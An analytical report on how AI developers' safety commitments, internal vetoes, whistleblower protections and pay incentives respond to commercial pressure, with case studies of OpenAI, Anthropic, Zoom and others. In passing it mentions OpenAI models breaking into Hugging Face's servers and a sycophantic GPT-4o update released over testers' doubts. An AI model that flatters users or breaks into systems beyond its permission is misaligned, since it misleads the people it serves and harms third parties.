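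The reviewer's staff need a budget, mainly in computing power, because they will rarely find the evidence for a refusal if they cannot run their experiments. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a new team that would work on controlling very capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

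Finally, a reviewer needs **protection from dismissal**. Anthropic's executives cannot fire the trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. But executives can normally fire the employees who run the tests, and the trustees rely on those employees' work for information.

A veto can fail if any one of these is missing. If each of the four is present 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four are present about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). In practice they are probably missing together, because a chief executive who wants to get a launch through can both withhold information and shorten the review.

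### Staff who object

Employees often know about a problem before any director does. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. The developer must send monthly updates to whoever made the report and tell its directors about reports every quarter. Some developers already had reporting channels before the law took effect in January 2026. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that no other leading developer had published its full policy.

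No public case shows such a channel stopping a launch, and the lack of a channel is not always the problem. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, testers told the company about their doubts, and it overruled them. A channel helps most when a manager is hiding something from the people in charge.

**Non-disparagement terms.** Former employees can speak more freely than current ones unless they have signed away the right. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

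Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. It said it had never taken anyone's shares.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, after a former employee raised the matter publicly, a founder acknowledged this and said that anyone who had signed such an agreement could disclose it and speak about safety. In both cases, the practice ended because of publicity, after internal objections had failed to end it.

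**The law.** SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. It has two important limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on the advertising team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.
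- It protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or private evaluators.

Anthropic's share sale gave its staff another protection, because federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report securities fraud. If Anthropic told investors that it had completed a safety test and an employee knew that it had not, the employee could report the false statement. Staff at OpenAI, which had not yet sold shares to the public, could still report fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company could not legally use a confidentiality agreement to stop them.

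None of this helps much with the commonest disagreement, in which a launch is legal and the employee thinks it unwise.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report of 9 October, gives both sides' accounts.

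OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information they had mishandled.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three fear that the way OpenAI communicated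 the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company that shares its security failures with an outside investigator needs rules about what its staff send, and the three may have broken one. OpenAI may also have punished the breach more severely because METR's findings were embarrassing. The strongest evidence on this point would be how OpenAI treats staff outside the safety teams who mishandle similar information. The foundation's safety committee could compare those cases with this one, read the messages and publish its conclusion without releasing them.

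In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a researcher who had sent directors a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said he had leaked information and that it did not fire him for raising concerns. He said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. The two disputed cases give OpenAI's staff a reason to be careful about what they send to outsiders, though they do not prove that the company punishes dissent.

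SB 53 would probably not protect a researcher for an ordinary exchange with METR, because the law's list of recipients does not include private evaluators. A developer's contract with an outside investigator could provide that protection by naming the employees who may talk to the investigator and listing what they may share. The developer could also agree that, for a year, it will not dismiss any of those employees without the approval of a director who does not work for the company. An employee who sold secrets to a rival would still be dismissed, since the director would have no reason to object.

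### Pay and targets

Nearly all employees have performance reviews, including the majority who will never report anything to a regulator. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that a large bonus for growth will draw effort away from harder-to-measure safety work, so it matters whether any developer rewards that work in employees' pay.

Microsoft offers the clearest example, though it concerns computer security rather than AI safety. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials, and a government review blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. In 2024, the company made security part of every employee's performance review and based a third of the individual part of its top executives' cash bonuses on their security work. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller bonus that year because of the attack, and the board cut it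 by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly in shares, so the cut was largely symbolic.

In 2019, Facebook, now Meta, added progress on "major social issues" to the goals that determined staff bonuses. The company judged its own progress, and the goal did not prevent staff from approving the chatbot rules for minors that Reuters exposed in 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicised a rule tying bonuses to safety or privacy results, so outsiders cannot judge whether such a rule would work there.

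Anthropic's founders have also weakened their own financial motive by pledging to give away 80% of their shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the sale, each founder's holding would be worth about $21 billion, and the 20% they keep about $4 billion. Few people would notice the difference in their daily lives. But a founder who wants to give a lot to charity also benefits from a high share price, so the pledge makes greed a less likely motive for a reckless launch without removing the pressure to grow.

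Under a badly designed safety bonus, managers can still earn more by skipping safety work. Suppose 80% of a manager's bonus depends on growth and 20% on safety. A manager who launches on time and skips the safety work scores 100% on growth and nothing on safety, and receives 80% of the bonus. A manager who delays the launch to do the work scores 70% on growth and 100% on safety, and receives 76%.

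If the company multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, the first manager gets nothing and the second gets 70%. This gives managers a strong reason to do the safety work, but also to hide its failures. The safety score should therefore reward finding and reporting problems, and someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch should award it.

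## Judging from outside whether a company gave way

Outsiders seldom learn how a developer works out its managers' bonuses. A journalist, regulator or buyer who sees a commitment change usually has the old text, the new text and the company's explanation, and wants to know whether money was behind it. That is really three questions:

- Did the commitment weaken?
- Did the company's practice weaken?
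- Did commercial pressure cause the change?

A company's commitments and its practice don't always change together. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India broke a rule that was still in force, so the company's practice weakened while its commitment stayed the same. OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025 but still paused some training over a safety concern in August 2026.

### Comparing the texts

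An overall impression of a long policy is a poor guide to whether a company gave way, because a new version can add ten pages of procedure while dropping the most important sentence. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) split safety frameworks into single commitments and looked for each one in the next version. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds them, what the company discloses, or what must follow from a test result.

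Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. That figure makes the frameworks look worse than they are because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to 48%. Neither percentage shows whether a framework became weaker overall, since losing one commitment to pause may matter more than gaining ten about paperwork.

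Developers often leave readers to find the changes themselves. Eight of the pairs came with a published explanation but no full mark-up. For 64% of the material changes in those pairs, the explanation did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it gave no hint at all. The explanations failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments but only 52% of the strengthened ones.

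This does not prove concealment, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. Staff who summarise a revision tend to describe the changes they intended, and may be proudest of what they added. AI models also did much of the classification, and no second person has checked it independently.

Anyone who relies on a policy should save a copy. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes. Readers can also use Open Terms Archive, a public record of online services' terms, which has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI providers twice a day since November 2025. Its earlier collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, covers 48 services from September 2023 to December 2025. Neither collection would show a change to a privately negotiated contract.

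People who read archived texts often mistake new wording for new practice. The company may be describing something it has done for years, or reserving a right it never uses.

### What the scorecards measure

Three scorecards compare AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly they develop AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much they disclose about their main models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether companies have kept promises first made in 2023 about testing, security and public trust.

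| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Indicators | 37, which experts weigh as they see fit | 100, each worth one point | 30, each met or not met |
| Evidence | Public sources and a survey, to June 2026 | Companies' own reports, or public information where a company sent none | Companies' own publications, to the end of 2024 |
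| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 | OpenAI, 83% |
| Lowest | Mistral, F | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Apple, 13% |
| Average | None given | 41 | 53% |

Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas for the AI Safety Index. Anthropic ranked first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C, Meta with a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ six months earlier, but its new score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the value of a C+, and one passage of the index still lists its grade as a C+.

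The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. This is good evidence on the first question, because anyone can compare the texts, but much weaker evidence on the second. Stuart Russell, one of the graders, went further on the Future of Life Institute's website, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised frameworks allow companies to take more risk, but do not show that any company plans this.

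The index does contain some evidence about practice. OpenAI indicated in the survey that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had been using it widely for a period. This unflattering answer is more credible than a flattering one would be, because OpenAI had nothing to gain by inventing it. In general, though, the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. Two of the index's indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a statement it organised against building superintelligence.

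Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, which business customers can fit with their own safety controls. The complaint is reasonable for some of the tests, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Their grades may therefore be stricter than another panel's, though this affects the companies' ranking less than the general level of the grades.

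The Future of Life Institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. So far the public evidence for this is mostly that more companies answer the questions than did at first.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this may not reflect an industry-wide retreat because the index itself changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, while 55 were new and some of the rest had become stricter. Fewer companies also took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average after companies responded to a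 first draft, so a company can also score badly because nobody there spent time on the process.

Specific omissions are better evidence than the average score. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

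Among the companies that declined to take part, one said it was not an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third thought this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses. The results count against the third company's argument, because the four companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the others, and IBM's score was the highest in the index's history.

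**The White House study.** Wang and colleagues turned eight loosely worded promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Because they accepted only what companies had published about themselves, a "no" means that they found no public proof. It does not mean that the company broke its promise. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but a company has good reasons not to describe its locks in public. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit 17%.)

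A "yes" can mean just as little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, several of them because they had no models that generate either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety organisations. The chatbot rules that Reuters later exposed show that those partnerships were weak evidence of protection.

The companies' own accounts are not much more informative. For a 2024 article, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories how they had kept their promises, and six replied. They described more progress on testing, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders.

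Like the Stanford study of privacy policies, these scorecards mostly measure what companies write. None of them tests why a company changed a commitment.

### Finding the cause

Commercial pressure caused a company to change a commitment if the company would have kept it without that pressure. Showing that the change was good for business doesn't establish this, because almost everything a company does has a commercial purpose in some sense. Evidence helps only if we would be more likely to see it when pressure caused the change than when it didn't.

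**Timing** can rule out a cause, because a decision cannot result from something that happened later. But two events in the same week prove very little. Suppose a large developer has 20 notable commercial events a year, such as funding rounds, launches and big contracts, and they fall on random days. The chance that at least one of them falls within seven days of a given policy change is

1 − (1 − 15/365)²⁰ ≈ 57%

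A journalist who looks for a suspicious event near a policy change will usually find one, even if the two are unconnected. Timing is stronger evidence if the journalist named the event in advance, or if drafts show that work on the change began just after the event.

It is easy to misjudge a company's motives from outside. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already required a new director of this kind by late October. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, explains this requirement but still describes the appointment as more like a "PR move" because it followed the news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The deadline explains why the foundation appointed someone that autumn, but not why it chose a well-known safety researcher, so publicity may still have influenced the choice.

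A company can also change its practices because of the law. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* reports that Meta agreed to offer people in the EU less personalised advertising from January 2026. The European Commission had fined Meta €200 million for giving users too little choice, and Meta changed the setting to comply. Someone who saw only the new setting might conclude that users had demanded it.

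**Internal documents** from lawsuits are often the best evidence, because people wrote them before they had to defend the decision, but one side may choose which ones the public sees. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission, OpenAI published a selection of genuine, relevant emails in which he had agreed that it needed billions of dollars and should share less of its research. A reader should look for the whole thread and check whether the person who made the decision ever saw the message. A worried email from an engineer shows that somebody raised a concern, but not why an executive overruled it.

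**Former staff** can explain what a document meant and who won the argument, but they usually know little beyond their own team. A safety researcher may know every objection to a launch and nothing about the finance meeting where the date was set. They may also have left on bad terms, which could bias their account. If five people heard the same story from one colleague, their accounts count as only one source. Hill and Valentino-DeVries' account of OpenAI's sycophantic update is persuasive partly because several employees described particular meetings, tests and messages, and OpenAI's account agreed with much of it.

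**Sales and usage figures** show how much pressure a company was under, but not whether it gave in. The usual mistake is to explain a decision with figures that came out after it. For example, Anthropic's slow third quarter of 2026 cannot explain why it planned a new system for storing customers' data before the quarter ended. To explain that, we would need the forecasts and customer complaints its executives had at the time.

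**Comparing a company with its rivals** can test whether pressure alone was enough to make it give way. If four companies face the same pressure and only one loosens its rules, something about that company must matter too. If all four do, competition is a plausible cause, but they may also have copied each other or found the same flaw in their old rules. The four weakened pledges in the AI Safety Index fit all three explanations. Rivals also seldom face the same pressure. For example, Anthropic had much less to lose than OpenAI by refusing advertising.

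### Zoom's terms of service, 2023

In March 2023, the video-meeting company Zoom rewrote its terms of service. The new terms gave it a broad licence to use customers' content for purposes including machine learning and artificial intelligence. The change attracted little attention until 6 August, when the website Stack Diary pointed it out and many users concluded that Zoom would train AI on their private meetings.

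The next day, Zoom added a sentence promising not to train its AI on audio, video or chat without the customer's consent. On 11 August it said it would not use such content to train its own or anyone else's AI models at all.

| Evidence | For a commercial motive in March | Against, or open |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The licence expressly mentioned AI | Zoom said it wanted clear rights to provide services such as meeting recordings |
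| Timing | Zoom announced new generative AI features the same month | Those features had to process customers' content even if Zoom never trained on it |
| Sales | Annual growth had fallen from 326% in the first pandemic year to about 7%, and Zoom had just cut 15% of its staff | Slow growth does not show who wanted the clause or why |
| Practice | Zoom invited customers who tried the new features to share content for training | It asked for their consent separately |
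| Rivals | Microsoft was adding AI to its own meeting software | Microsoft promised not to train on business customers' data, so competition did not force Zoom's wording |
| Company's account | None | Eric Yuan, the chief executive, blamed a failure in Zoom's internal process |

Zoom's written commitment weakened in March, but by the end of the August changes it was stricter than the company's first correction. There is no good public evidence that Zoom's practices weakened, since the terms allowed more than Zoom said it was doing.

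Zoom's plans to sell AI features probably explain why its lawyers mentioned AI in the licence. The evidence does not show that Zoom intended to train on meetings without asking. Yuan's explanation served the company's interests, but it fits how quickly Zoom gave up the right. A company that had built its plans around customers' recordings would probably have defended the clause longer. Emails from the people who drafted it could show what Zoom intended, but Zoom has not published them.

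We can be much more confident about why Zoom changed its terms in August, because it did so twice within five days of the story and each change directly addressed the complaint. The clearest effect of commercial pressure in this case was therefore to strengthen the commitment. Reporting in early August that Zoom had started to train AI on customers' calls to make money would have meant confusing the legal right to do so with actually doing it, and assuming the motive.

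Adobe had a similar dispute in June 2024, after it asked users to accept terms that mentioned "automated and manual" review of their content. Many feared that Adobe would train AI on their work. Adobe said it did not do this and wrote that into its terms later that month. It is doubtful whether the original commitment had even weakened.

### What a buyer should ask

A buyer has an advantage over a journalist, because it can demand evidence before it pays. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, fit the company that makes them and allow the public to check them. The bank can apply the same standard in its contract and in later audits:

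1. **Which text binds you?** The contract should include a dated copy of every policy the bank relies on. A link lets the developer change the terms by editing a web page.
2. **How will you tell us about changes?** The contract should require a marked-up copy and advance notice of any looser term, and let the bank leave without a penalty if it objects.
3. **What happens to data you already hold?** The old terms should continue to apply to it unless the bank agrees otherwise in writing.
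4. **Does the promise cover the way we use the model?** The answer should name each product, model and cloud service, and every other company that handles the text.
5. **How often did you use your exceptions last year?** A developer that may keep flagged text for two years can report how many conversations it kept and how many its staff read.
6. **Who checked, and what did they examine?** An auditor who read the deletion policy has shown that one exists. The bank needs an auditor who looked for old text in the live systems and the backups, and it should ask what the auditor was not allowed to see.
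7. **Who can override the rule?** The developer should keep a record of each override, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it, and let the auditor read it.

The bank can also test for itself whether its prompts are used for training, by putting a few hundred invented sentences into them, keeping those sentences out of every other document, and later checking whether a new model can complete them. If it can, it was almost certainly trained on the bank's text. The bank learns little from a failure, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

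The bank can also test for commercial pressure directly by asking whether the developer has exempted any other customer from its safety or privacy rules. The developer may not be free to name the customer, but it can say how many exemptions it has granted, which rules they affect and whether they put the bank's data at greater risk. If the contract requires the developer to update this answer every year, it cannot hide a later exemption without making a false statement to the bank.
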